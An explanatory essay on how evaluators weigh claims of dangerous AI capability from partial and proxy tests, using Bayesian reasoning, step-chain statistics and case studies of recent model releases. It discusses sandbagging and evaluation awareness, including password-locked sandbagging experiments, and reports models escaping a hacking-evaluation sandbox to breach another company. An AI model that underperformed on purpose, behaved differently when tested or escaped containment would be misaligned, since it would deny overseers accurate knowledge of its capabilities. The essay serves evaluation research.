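# Crediting claims of dangerous AI capability from partial tests

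## What a dangerous capability claim says, and why the full test is rarely run

AI developers and government institutes test new models for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping with a biological weapon or attacking a power company's computers. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards. Almost all of these tests stop well short of the harm. A common kind consists of written questions about virology. If a model answers them as well as a trained virologist does, someone might conclude that it could help an amateur make a weapon, but even an accurate score may not establish that.

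Answering test questions correctly is far from giving an amateur practical help. The right answers may not even reflect understanding. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) points out that a model can answer questions on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, by guessing or by eliminating the wrong options. The researcher Luca Righetti describes the other obstacles in *dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024). Laboratory work needs detailed plans, called protocols, and someone has to adapt each one to the laboratory at hand. A molecular biologist he quotes compares this to making meringues in a kitchen that differs from the recipe writer's. When the work fails, someone has to find out why. A model that can diagnose an expert's problem may still be of little use to an amateur who doesn't know what to ask, or who lacks the manual skill to act on the advice. Equipment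 costs money, and some suppliers check who is buying. Finally, the amateur might have got equally far with a search engine, in which case the model added nothing.

A *dangerous capability claim* is a statement that an AI system, alone or with a specified user, can bring about a specified serious harm. The most direct support for such a claim is an *end-to-end demonstration*, a test in which evaluators carry out every step up to the harmful outcome, or a harmless equivalent, in one run under realistic conditions. Evaluators usually have to rely on less direct tests. A *partial test* covers some of the steps that the outcome requires. A *proxy test*, such as the virology questions, measures something easier or safer to test that evaluators take to indicate the capability they care about.

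### The parts of a claim

The claim "This model can help make a bioweapon" is too vague to test. It needs to specify the system, the user, the tools and budget, the outcome, the success rate, and the obstacles.

A claim should give the system's version as well as its name. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, also want to know whether it is a base model or has been fine-tuned (trained further for some purpose), and what its operating context is. That context includes the tools it can use, its settings, and its inference budget, which limits how much text or computation it may use on a task.

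Such details can greatly change a result. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google DeepMind, cite a team that raised scores on a hacking benchmark by up to twenty times through tools and step-by-step reasoning, among other techniques. *Elicitation* is the effort to get a system's best performance in a test through prompts, tools, further training and computing budget. How much effort is enough depends on who the claim is about. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to match their elicitation to the abilities of likely misusers and to the model's expected use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

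A dangerous capability claim can be very specific about the user. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting these tests, gives the example of a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, trying to make a pathogen from a named regulatory category. If the group were a university laboratory instead, the same test score would bear on a different claim.

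The outcome is hard to define precisely. Developers' safety policies, and some laws, set a *capability threshold*, the level of ability at which they require stronger safeguards. Shah and colleagues say that thresholds can be fairly abstract. Their example is a model that can help an amateur build a bioweapon in a way that "meaningfully increases" the amateur's ability to cause severe harm. They note that someone still has to quantify "meaningfully" and decide which weapons count.

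Reliability is most often left out. Righetti asks whether drastic action would be justified if 5% of amateurs succeeded, or 50%, but doesn't answer. The answer depends partly on how many people would try. A lone attacker with a 5% chance would probably fail, but if a thousand people tried, about 50 would succeed on average. Resistance also affects whether an attack succeeds, since a model may refuse requests, a supplier may ask for credentials, and network staff may notice an intruder. Breaking into an undefended test network therefore supports a claim only about undefended networks.

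A claim of dangerous capability also raises the question of what the user could have done without AI. *Uplift* is how much better a person performs with the system than without it. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, centres evaluation on this comparison. It also lists the human interventions and physical constraints that remain after the model's contribution.

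Some disputes turn out to be about different claims once each claim is spelled out. Musheno describes a study in which non-experts with a model were more likely to write a workable virology protocol than non-experts with only the internet. Musheno notes that this supports a claim about writing protocols but leaves open whether a model helps with production. One reader may take the study as proof that AI now gives would-be attackers real help, and another may reply that nobody made anything, though the two can agree about every number in it. A third might object to the choice of user. One commenter on Righetti's essay called the amateur's lack of bench skills "a very thin line of defense", since plenty of people with radical beliefs also have science degrees. Repeating the protocol study would not resolve that disagreement, because it concerns who the attacker would be.

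This is a reason to write the claim down before running the test, as *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) proposes. The paper also proposes checking whether a system that lacks the capability can pass the test. If it can, the test does not measure the capability.

### Why evaluators settle for less

The most direct way to test whether a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon would be to give an amateur the model and see whether they succeed. Shah and colleagues write that "it may not be possible to run evaluations end-to-end" for reasons of ethics or cost. They therefore define proxy tasks that they believe correlate closely with the dangerous ability, and measure performance on those. For example, instead of having an amateur try to build the weapon, evaluators can check whether the model helps that person pass a multiple-choice test about making a pathogen.

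The full test is ethically objectionable because, if it succeeded, it would create the thing that everyone wants to prevent. It can also be illegal or unsafe. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that testing the full extent of a risk often raises legal and safety problems, both in offensive hacking and in work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Even a harmless equivalent needs a secure environment, and containment can fail. In July 2026, models undergoing a hacking evaluation at OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Musheno concludes that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises, and that after such failures evaluators should not try to make them do so.

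Cost is a less dramatic obstacle, but it rules out more tests. Righetti sketched a "gold standard" trial in which non-experts try to create a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. Each would get $50,000, a secure space fitted out like a garage laboratory, and perhaps three months. With a hundred participants, the grants would total $5 million, and supervision, prizes and the laboratories would cost extra. The head of the evaluation company EquiStamp told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), that a realistic hacking test on unpublished software flaws would require buying information about the flaws on the exploit market for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

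Time is another obstacle. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that comparisons on automated benchmarks take days, and that closer study of a suspected dangerous skill takes a few days to a couple of weeks. Some outside testers told Axios that they used to get weeks with a new model and now get days. A three-month trial does not fit in that time, and the developer might well have a newer model by the time it ended.

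Proxies avoid these problems by testing a different task, which raises the central problem of whether the results carry over to the dangerous one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) accepts that studies of harmful uplift must use ethically acceptable proxies, but warns that performance on them does not always predict what happens in real settings. It suggests measuring how similar the proxy is to the real task, and requiring evidence that scores on one task predict scores on similar tasks before anyone extrapolates further. Its example of a passing mark is an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, meaning that the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in results not used to fit the prediction. That could still leave nearly three quarters unexplained, and nobody can check the prediction directly on the dangerous task itself.

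### The ladder of evidence

Kinds of evidence differ in how much of this guesswork they leave. The Frontier Model Forum ranks automated tests below work with experts and human participants, and treats realistic simulation as the most direct measure widely available. Adding what happens outside tests altogether gives a ladder, from weakest to strongest:

1. Knowledge questions show what a model can recall or work out on paper. They are quick to run and connect only indirectly to harm.
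2. Single tasks require the model to do one piece of the work, such as finding the fault in a failed protocol or solving a self-contained security puzzle.
3. Expert probing, or red teaming, puts specialists in the attacker's role, where they can follow up a promising answer as a fixed list of questions cannot. Much then rests on the specialists' judgement.
4. Controlled trials with people compare participants who have the model with participants who don't, and so measure uplift directly.
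5. Full simulation runs an attack from beginning to end against safe stand-ins. For hacking the usual setting is a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network on which a person or an AI system can attempt the whole attack.
6. Events in the world, such as the Hugging Face breach, show that a system did something under real conditions. Investigators then have to reconstruct how much help it had and how often it would succeed again.

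This order is approximate. A small trial can miss a real effect because of statistical noise, and a well-made set of single tasks may be more informative than a careless simulation. Trials can also overstate the danger, because the organisers give participants a clear goal, a laboratory and materials, all of which a real attacker would have to find. Because the higher-ranked tests are so expensive, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recommends a tiered approach that reserves the more rigorous evaluations for only some models.

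### Ruling out, ruling in, and two ways to be wrong

*Rule-out evidence* is evidence that a system lacks a capability, usually because it failed at something easier than the real task. *Rule-in evidence* is evidence that it has the capability, usually because it succeeded at something about as hard. A single test often provides only one of the two. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary multiple-choice test on laboratory troubleshooting, where human novices score 60%. Giving advice in a real laboratory is harder than picking an answer from a list, so a model that scores below 60% very probably can't give expert advice. A score above 60% is only minor evidence that it can, so the model would need further testing. McCaslin and colleagues want evaluators to set such a cut-off before running the test, so nobody can move it after seeing the score.

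Righetti complained in 2024 that people across the field were reassured when a model failed a test, but responded to a pass with a harder test and more argument. He worried that models would eventually pass every available test and decision-makers would still find the evidence too weak to act on.

Evaluators can credit a false claim, which leads the developer to lock down or delay a harmless model and hurts both the company and everyone who would have benefited from it. Or they can dismiss a true claim and let a dangerous model out. Barnett and Thiergart, in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), identify an assumption that can lead to the second error: that a model which does not show a capability in testing probably cannot do harm with it. The assumption fails if elicitation was weak, if experts picked the wrong obstacle to test, if an attacker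 combines two models that make up for each other's weaknesses, or if the system deliberately underperforms, which is known as *sandbagging*. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

The Frontier Model Forum holds that missing a harmful capability has graver consequences than running extra tests, so developers may err on the side of testing too many models. This is persuasive when caution means another week's work, but less obviously right when it means withholding a useful model for a year. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues describe policymakers as facing an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. The same test result may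 justify a minor precaution but fall far short of justifying a burdensome one.

### Ability and inclination

A claim about what a system can do doesn't cover what it is disposed to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the word "propensities" for a model's systematic tendencies to behave in particular ways, and says that evaluations often confuse them with capability or with refusal. A model that declines to answer questions about pathogens scores zero, as does one that knows nothing about them. Some developers therefore keep versions that refuse less, solely for testing.

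The EU code of practice lists capabilities and propensities separately as sources of risk, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary. Offensive hacking ability is listed as a capability, and lawlessness or a poor fit with human intent as a propensity. How much propensity matters depends on the claim. When a malicious person uses the model, the person supplies the intent, and the model need only be able and willing to comply. When the worry is a system acting alone, its own tendencies help determine whether it causes harm. They don't change what it is able to do, so a well-behaved model may be able to break into a bank even if a badly behaved one tries and fails.

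### Why nuclear history is a useful comparison

Governments have had to make similar judgements about nuclear weapons since 1945. A state cannot order a rival to demonstrate its bomb, and a state that has given up test explosions must assess its own warheads from component tests, computer models and old data. Those making these judgements risked both of the errors described above, either of which could have serious consequences, and they sometimes disagreed for decades over the same measurements. Some accepted that a weapon worked when nobody had seen it work in full, while others refused to believe in one after its makers had announced success. Enough of the record is now public to compare their conclusions with the evidence they had.

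## How a partial result changes the probability of the whole

Bayes' rule is the standard method for working out how far a result should change a belief. Evaluators start with the odds that a dangerous capability claim is true and multiply them by the *likelihood ratio*. This is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. In symbols, with D for "the system is dangerous", R for the test result and a vertical bar for "given":

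P(D | R) / P(not D | R) = [P(D) / P(not D)] × [P(R | D) / P(R | not D)]

Suppose evaluators think, before a test, that a system has a 10% chance of being dangerous. A dangerous system would pass 95% of the time, and a harmless one would pass 60% of the time because the test is easy. Passing means doing well on the test, so it is evidence of danger. Out of 1,000 such systems, 100 would be dangerous, and 95 of those would pass. So would 540 of the 900 harmless ones. Of the 635 systems that pass, 95 are dangerous, so a pass raises the probability of danger from 10% to only about 15%. Of the 365 that fail, 5 are dangerous, so a failure lowers the probability to about 1.4%.

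*Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes a "weird one-directionality" in easy tests, which pass rates help explain. Dangerous systems rarely fail an easy test, so a failure is informative, but many harmless systems pass too, so a pass is weak evidence of danger. On a hard test, a pass is more informative than a failure. If 40% of dangerous systems and 1% of harmless ones pass, a pass raises the probability that a system is dangerous from 10% to about 82%, while a failure lowers it only to about 6%.

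A pass shows that the system can do the task in the test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* calls this a lower bound on capability. If a system answers 60% of a standard set of security questions, evaluators can expect a similar score on further questions from that set. But real attacks don't come from a standard set, and the 15% is the probability of the wider claim about harm.

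### When a dangerous system fails the test

The 95% in the example assumes that evaluators get close to the system's best performance. Suppose they don't, because they gave it poor tools or too little computing power, or because it is sandbagging, and a dangerous system passes only 60% of the time, the same as a harmless one. Then 60 of the 600 systems that pass are dangerous, as are 40 of the 400 that fail. Both shares are 10%, the same as before the test, so neither result changes the probability that a system is dangerous. Someone who hears only that the system failed may well feel reassured anyway.

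| Invented test | Dangerous systems that pass | Harmless systems that pass | Probability of danger after a pass | Probability of danger after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, good elicitation | 95% | 60% | 15% | 1.4% |
| Easy, poor elicitation or sandbagging | 60% | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Hard | 40% | 1% | 82% | 6% |

Kaur (2026) likewise argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a procedure for provoking harmful output provides no evidence about whether a model is safe if it works equally often on safe and unsafe models, even if it works 90% of the time. Evaluators therefore need the pass rates for both safe and dangerous systems. To estimate the rate for dangerous systems, they need a positive control, a reference model that definitely has the capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests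 elicit the capability.

Computing budgets are one reason to doubt a figure like 95%. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave models different budgets of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Models solved about 8% of its narrow hacking tasks only with 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million. Evaluators with a smaller budget would have recorded those tasks as beyond the model. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, although AISI cautions that it ran too few attempts to estimate the true rates precisely. Newer models gained disproportionately from bigger budgets, as the news site The Decoder reported in *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. If so, a budget that was adequate for last year's model may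 understate what this year's model can do, and evaluators would do better to base the budget on what a plausible attacker could afford.

Sandbagging is harder to measure, because a successful sandbagger looks like a weak model. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, dealt with this by creating their own sandbaggers. One team trained five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 working hours to identify the sandbaggers without training any of the models. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and accused all three honest models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, still worse than chance.

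When the team trained a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a question from the test, the model's full performance came back every time. Honest models sometimes improved too, so a jump in the score didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. This makes it harder to catch sandbaggers, but it matters less for judging capability. If one worked example brings out an ability, a user who can train the model could bring it out too.

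Two things limit how far this carries over. Training on other tasks did not work, so evaluators would need a correct example of the task they are testing, which for a dangerous task they may not have or want. Taylor and colleagues also warn that an ability locked behind a password may be easier to recover than one that a model hides for its own reasons.

It is much less clear whether models on the market sandbag of their own accord. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Business Standard, India, September 2026) describes Anthropic's risk report for the year. Anthropic found that its models sometimes recognised a test and changed their behaviour, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It thought they might do so more often than its methods could detect. It also said that models could underperform on dangerous capability tests, either on human instructions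 or by their own choice. Kumari mentions no case of a model hiding a dangerous ability this way. Still, Anthropic plans to keep using evidence that doesn't depend on realistic tests, such as monitoring models after release.

Some researchers conclude that failed tests are not yet strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, holds that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability". *Safety Cases* (2024), which examines how developers might argue that a system is safe, is more optimistic, but calls for a large margin of safety because better tools could later make a model more capable. These positions are fairly close, since the strength of the evidence depends on how badly the model fails. A model that fails tasks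 far easier than the dangerous one would need an implausibly large elicitation gap to be dangerous, but a model that fails narrowly could have done so because of its token budget.

### Chains of steps

Most catastrophic outcomes require several steps, and evaluators often test the steps one at a time. If a system succeeds at each of six steps 90% of the time, independently, it completes all six about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). At 70% per step, it completes all six about 12% of the time. A 90% success rate per step would give about 3% over 32 steps, the length of the simulated attack at issue in the dispute over Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

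These figures can badly understate the danger, because real attackers can try again. With one retry at each step, a 70% success rate becomes 91%, and the chance of completing all six steps rises from 12% to 57%. With two retries per step, it reaches 85%. The higher figures assume that a failed attempt does little to hinder the next one. An intruder may not get a second try if the network's staff notice the first, and failed laboratory work uses up materials and time.

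Human help can matter even more. Suppose a system succeeds 90% of the time at each of five steps but only 5% of the time at the sixth. It completes the whole chain about 3% of the time alone, but about 59% of the time with someone who can reliably do the sixth step. A poor end-to-end result for the system alone is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform with a skilled accomplice.

Failures can also share a cause. Imagine that a system succeeds at every step against 70% of targets and at none against the rest. Each step still scores 70%, but now the whole chain succeeds 70% of the time instead of 12%. Retrying achieves nothing, because the same targets defeat it every time. The general formula doesn't assume independence:

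P(all steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

To use it, evaluators have to measure how often the system completes each step after completing the earlier ones. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for hacking in *RangeFactory*, using 1,148 cyber ranges in which an attacker had to break into three machines in order. Kimi-K3, the best of the four models they tested, took the first machine in 73.8% of runs, the first two in 64.2% and all three in 55.7%. Cubing the first figure would have given a prediction of about 40% for all three. The actual rate was higher because, after taking one machine, Kimi-K3 took the next about 87% of the time. This is probably partly because runs that succeeded at one stage were more likely to succeed at the next, though the later machines may simply have been easier.

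Help also had a large effect in these tests. For the 55.7% result, the model had a briefing that named each target's known flaw and supplied any credentials it needed. With only an entry address and an objective, Kimi-K3 completed 15.4% of the chains. The higher figure is relevant if the claim is about an attacker who already has the information in the briefing; otherwise, the lower one is.

A chain can also break between steps that work separately. For example, the machine an agent has just taken over might lack a tool the agent needs, or network rules might block a connection. Jiang and colleagues assembled their ranges from flaws that an AI agent had already exploited one by one. They sampled 200 combinations that had passed a compatibility check and gave an agent a working procedure for each flaw. It completed 89 of the chains at the first attempt, and guided retries brought the total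 to 120. Of 77 chains that failed because the agent had carried out the attack badly, 14 succeeded with extra time alone, and 31 succeeded with extra time and an explanation of what had gone wrong.

Some of the remaining chains may have been possible, since a stronger model later completed 12 of 150 that the first agent had failed. But evaluators with only the separate results would have seen every component marked as a success and couldn't have told which chains could be completed. Success at each step is therefore weaker evidence for the whole than one would infer from multiplying the percentages, unless someone has also tested the transitions between steps.

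### When nothing succeeds

Developers sometimes report that a system never succeeded at a dangerous task, but the strength of this evidence depends on the number of trials. If the true success rate is p, then n independent trials all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability is 5%. After 10 failed trials the bound is about 26%, so the system might still succeed a quarter of the time. After 300 it is about 1%. For more than about 30 trials, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same bound (the rule of three).

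The rule comes from medicine, where a small trial may find no cases of a serious side effect. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand as the classic warning that zero events do not mean zero risk. Later medical authors recommended stating an upper bound even for complications nobody had seen. Stating one would also be useful in AI evaluation, because a 1% success rate can be alarming when many people may try.

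It isn't always obvious what counts as a trial. Suppose a developer gives a system ten tasks, with thirty attempts at each, and it solves none. Counting attempts gives 300 trials and a bound of 1%. But thirty attempts at one task may all fail for the same reason. Counting tasks gives ten trials and a bound of 26% on the share of similar tasks that the system could solve within thirty attempts. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that developers' reports also used different units. An OpenAI result came from repeated runs at a single task, an Anthropic result counted tasks with thirty attempts each, and a Google Gemini report allowed 5 to 30 attempts depending on difficulty. If a developer doesn't state the number of trials or how it rounded, a reported 0% may not mean zero successes.

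Trials are also easy to miscount when an expert does the probing. Kaur points out that an expert who makes a hundred probes, adapting each to the last answer, has run only one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different expert or a new random start.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, turns the reasoning about zero successes into a formal test. It puts the burden of proof on the claim of absence. Evaluators choose a success rate that would be unacceptable, assume the system reaches it, and drop the assumption only if the system succeeds too rarely to fit it. If the unacceptable rate is 1% and evaluators accept a 5% risk of wrongly clearing the system, they need 299 trials without a success. If the system succeeds once, they need about 470 trials in total.

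The paper also corrects for the number of capabilities tested. Evaluators usually test several, and each test adds another chance of wrongly concluding that a capability is absent. With five capabilities, the simplest correction raises the requirement from 299 trials to 459 for each. Evaluators can reduce the number of trials by recalculating after each one and stopping once the evidence is sufficient. This takes up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. When Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited negative results had too little statistical power to support the policy claims that accompanied them.

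The test assumes that trials are independent. To draw conclusions about misuse, evaluators must also assume that the system would succeed no more often in real use than in the test. A system that is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, could fail all 299 trials and be judged safe even if the statistics were done correctly.

How much zero successes tell an evaluator also depends on how rare the harm would be. A benchmark of ordinary size can give real reassurance about common failures but almost none about rare ones. Kaur considers a model that produces no harmful output on a benchmark of 520 prompts. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the model's true rate is an unacceptable 1%, and a 90% chance that it is an acceptable 0.5%. The clean result cuts the 10% to about 0.8%. If the two rates are ten times lower, 0.1% and 0.05%, it cuts the 10% only to about 8%, because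 even the worse model would usually produce no harmful output in 520 prompts. Kaur assumes these rates for illustration, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.

All of this concerns one kind of test repeated many times. Evaluators also have to decide which levels of difficulty to cover, and a gap in the coverage can hide a dangerous system. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this by placing every system and test on a single scale of danger. Each part of the scale has a sensitivity, which is high where evaluators have many good tests. The chance that they miss a system beyond the threshold falls exponentially with the total sensitivity between the threshold and the system's true level:

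P(miss) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), taken from the threshold to the system's level

Here r is the sensitivity at each point. In one illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and the system has reached 10. With a sensitivity of 0.5 throughout, evaluators miss that the system has crossed the threshold about 8% of the time. If the sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6 because nobody has built harder tests, they miss it about 40% of the time. Test-builders should therefore develop tests for levels beyond the threshold before any system gets there.

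The numbers are illustrative, and the assumptions are strong. Real dangers may not fit on one scale, since a system can be good at hacking and poor at biology. Bova and colleagues also assume that no system passes a test above its true level, which rules out the false alarms that made the easy test at the start of this section so uninformative. The model can therefore estimate how often evaluators would miss a danger, but not how often they would report one that isn't there.

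### When a small probability justifies a precaution

A 1.4% probability of danger is too low to justify announcing that a system is dangerous, but it may still be sensible to pay for precautions. A precaution is worth taking when it costs less than the probability of danger multiplied by the loss it would avert if the danger is real.

In another invented example, releasing a dangerous system without extra safeguards leads to an expected loss of $1 billion, after allowing for the chance that nobody misuses it. Safeguards cost $2 million and would avert half the loss, so they are worth buying if the probability that the system is dangerous is above 0.4%. It is still above that after the system fails the easy test, so the developer should buy them whatever the result. Withholding the system for a year would avert the whole loss but cost $200 million, which is worth it only if the probability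 is above 20%. Passing the easy test raises the probability to no more than 15%. The test would therefore change neither decision, and the developer could have worked that out before paying for it.

Companies have adopted safeguards on similar reasoning, without claiming to have established the danger. Kaur's version of the rule compares the harm from releasing a dangerous model with the harm from delaying a safe one. If releasing a dangerous model is a hundred times worse, a developer should release only when the probability of danger is below about 1%, so 1.4% is still too high. Getting the probability that low through clean results can take many trials. Starting from even odds, evaluators would need 915 clean trials to distinguish a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, and about 92,000 to distinguish a rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 20,000.

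A sceptic may object that all these probabilities are guesses, since nobody has a thousand comparable systems to count. That is fair for the 10% starting figure, but some decisions hardly depend on it. If the system failed the easy test, someone who started at 5% would end up at about 0.7%, and someone who started at 30% would end up at about 5%. In the invented example, both should buy the safeguards. They would disagree about whether to withhold the system, but only if it passed the test.

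The probability that a system is dangerous after it fails the test depends strongly on the chance that a dangerous system would fail. The example put that chance at 5%. If it is really 20%, a failure leaves the probability of danger at about 5% instead of 1.4%. Evaluators can investigate this chance by running the test on a positive control, raising the token budget, or training the system on a correct example to see whether its score jumps.

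Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want regulators to require this kind of openness. Developers would publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and outside experts would review the justifications. Evaluations of existing models rest on three main assumptions: that evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm, that a system which fails the proxy task could not manage the dangerous one, and that elicitation was adequate. The second would be false if a system could cause the same harm by an unexpected route that doesn't require the tested skill. For future models, evaluators must also assume that warning signs will appear before the dangerous ability does, and early enough for somebody to notice them.

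Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for existing models when the worry is human misuse, because evaluators can get better access to the model than an attacker would have. They see no clear way to justify them for systems acting autonomously, because such a system might find routes to harm that no human would think of. Declaring the assumptions is therefore a better answer to the sceptic about human misuse than about autonomous systems.

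They would also halt development whenever the justifications are inadequate, even if no test has found a danger. The cost rule does not always support this. Halting is among the most expensive precautions, so an unproven assumption about elicitation could justify it only if the possible loss, multiplied by its remaining probability, exceeded the cost of halting.

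## Safeguards adopted because danger could not be ruled out

Since 2025, AI companies have several times put a new model under heavy safeguards while admitting that they did not know whether it was dangerous. They usually say they "cannot rule out" a capability, meaning that the tests did not show that the model lacks it. That can justify safeguards under the cost rule described above, but it isn't a finding that the model has the capability.

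### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These protections include separate models that monitor conversations and block a narrow class of weapons information, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. A model reaches the relevant capability threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic concentrated on biology.

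Anthropic's most direct test of Claude Opus 4 was a controlled trial of planning, described in the model's system card, the document that reports a model's tests and safeguards. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. All the participants still made critical errors.

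Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. The result was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic called it "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". This caution was reasonable with so few participants. Anthropic gives both averages as plus or minus 13 points. If that is the spread among participants, a rough 95% interval for the uplift runs from about 1.7 to 3.7, which includes the 2.8 limit. If it is the margin of error on the averages, the interval is wider.

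The trial had almost no chance of showing that the model was over the threshold. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect scores in the other group would have meant a 4-times uplift, below the 5-times threshold. A written plan is also only a proxy, and Anthropic acknowledges that such trials leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and an attacker's persistence. Even so, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which covers seven developers, lists a trial only for Anthropic.

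The other tests gave mixed results. For two long virology tasks, Anthropic had decided to rule the capability out if a model scored below 50% and rule it in if the model scored above 80%. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other when allowed five attempts. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of the cut-off of 27 and one fewer than its predecessor. Another test required a model to design genetic material that would both work and get past suppliers' screening. Every model met only one of the two requirements. Deloitte's specialists questioned Opus 4 for three days and found substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers.

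In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic concluded, "we have not determined whether the ASL-3 Standard is required for this model". It said it had chosen the safeguards before it had these results. After its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it had decided to protect the next and most advanced one in any case, partly to practice running the protections, so the scores mainly confirmed an existing plan.

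They did make a difference to Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time without ASL-3. Its uplift in the planning trial was 1.70 times. On the virology tasks it scored 55% and 63.5%, in the middle zone that was supposed to lead to further evaluation. Anthropic cleared it on the evidence as a whole, which included Deloitte's view that it was clearly weaker than Opus 4. A middle score therefore had no fixed consequence, and the decision for both models depended on judgement.

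### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, which browses the web, runs code and carries out tasks for a user. The company's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, has two thresholds, High and, above it, Critical. In biology, a model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI said it would "treat this launch as High capability", although it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could give such help.

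The written tests showed little change. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, the agent did no better than earlier models, all of which had already beaten the average human score of 40%. On 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory procedures, it did better than any earlier model but scored below the 42% median of 19 scientists with doctorates.

Outside specialists saw more of a difference. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the agent ten questions that require thorough literature searches. The agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. However, SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which tilts the comparison in the agent's favour. OpenAI also invited seven experts to spend three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and others with laboratory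 experience. An inexperienced user would still need practical skills and judgement, and the agent made errors that could waste months of work and thousands of dollars even for a semi-experienced attacker.

None of this shows that a novice could succeed. OpenAI argued that earlier models were already nearly at the threshold, and that several small improvements together could push a model past it. This reasoning guards against a real mistake, since a company that compares each model only with the last can cross a threshold without ever seeing a large change. But it doesn't explain how to tell when a model has crossed the threshold, and it applies equally to later models. OpenAI repeated the sentence about lacking definitive evidence almost word for word when it released GPT-5 that August.

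### GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI extended the practice to hacking. Its High threshold for cybersecurity covers a model that removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. For GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, OpenAI used three tests as "canaries", or early warnings. They covered professional-level security puzzles, flaws in real web applications, and 15 scenarios on a cyber range.

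The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the required level on all three tests. It only matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on the puzzles. On the web applications, which OpenAI used to measure consistency, it scored 90%, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex, a difference of about one of the 34 challenges OpenAI ran. The clearest gain was on the cyber range, where it passed 12 scenarios, up from 8. One success in 16 attempts counted as a pass, so the 12 includes any scenario the model could sometimes complete and doesn't measure its reliability.

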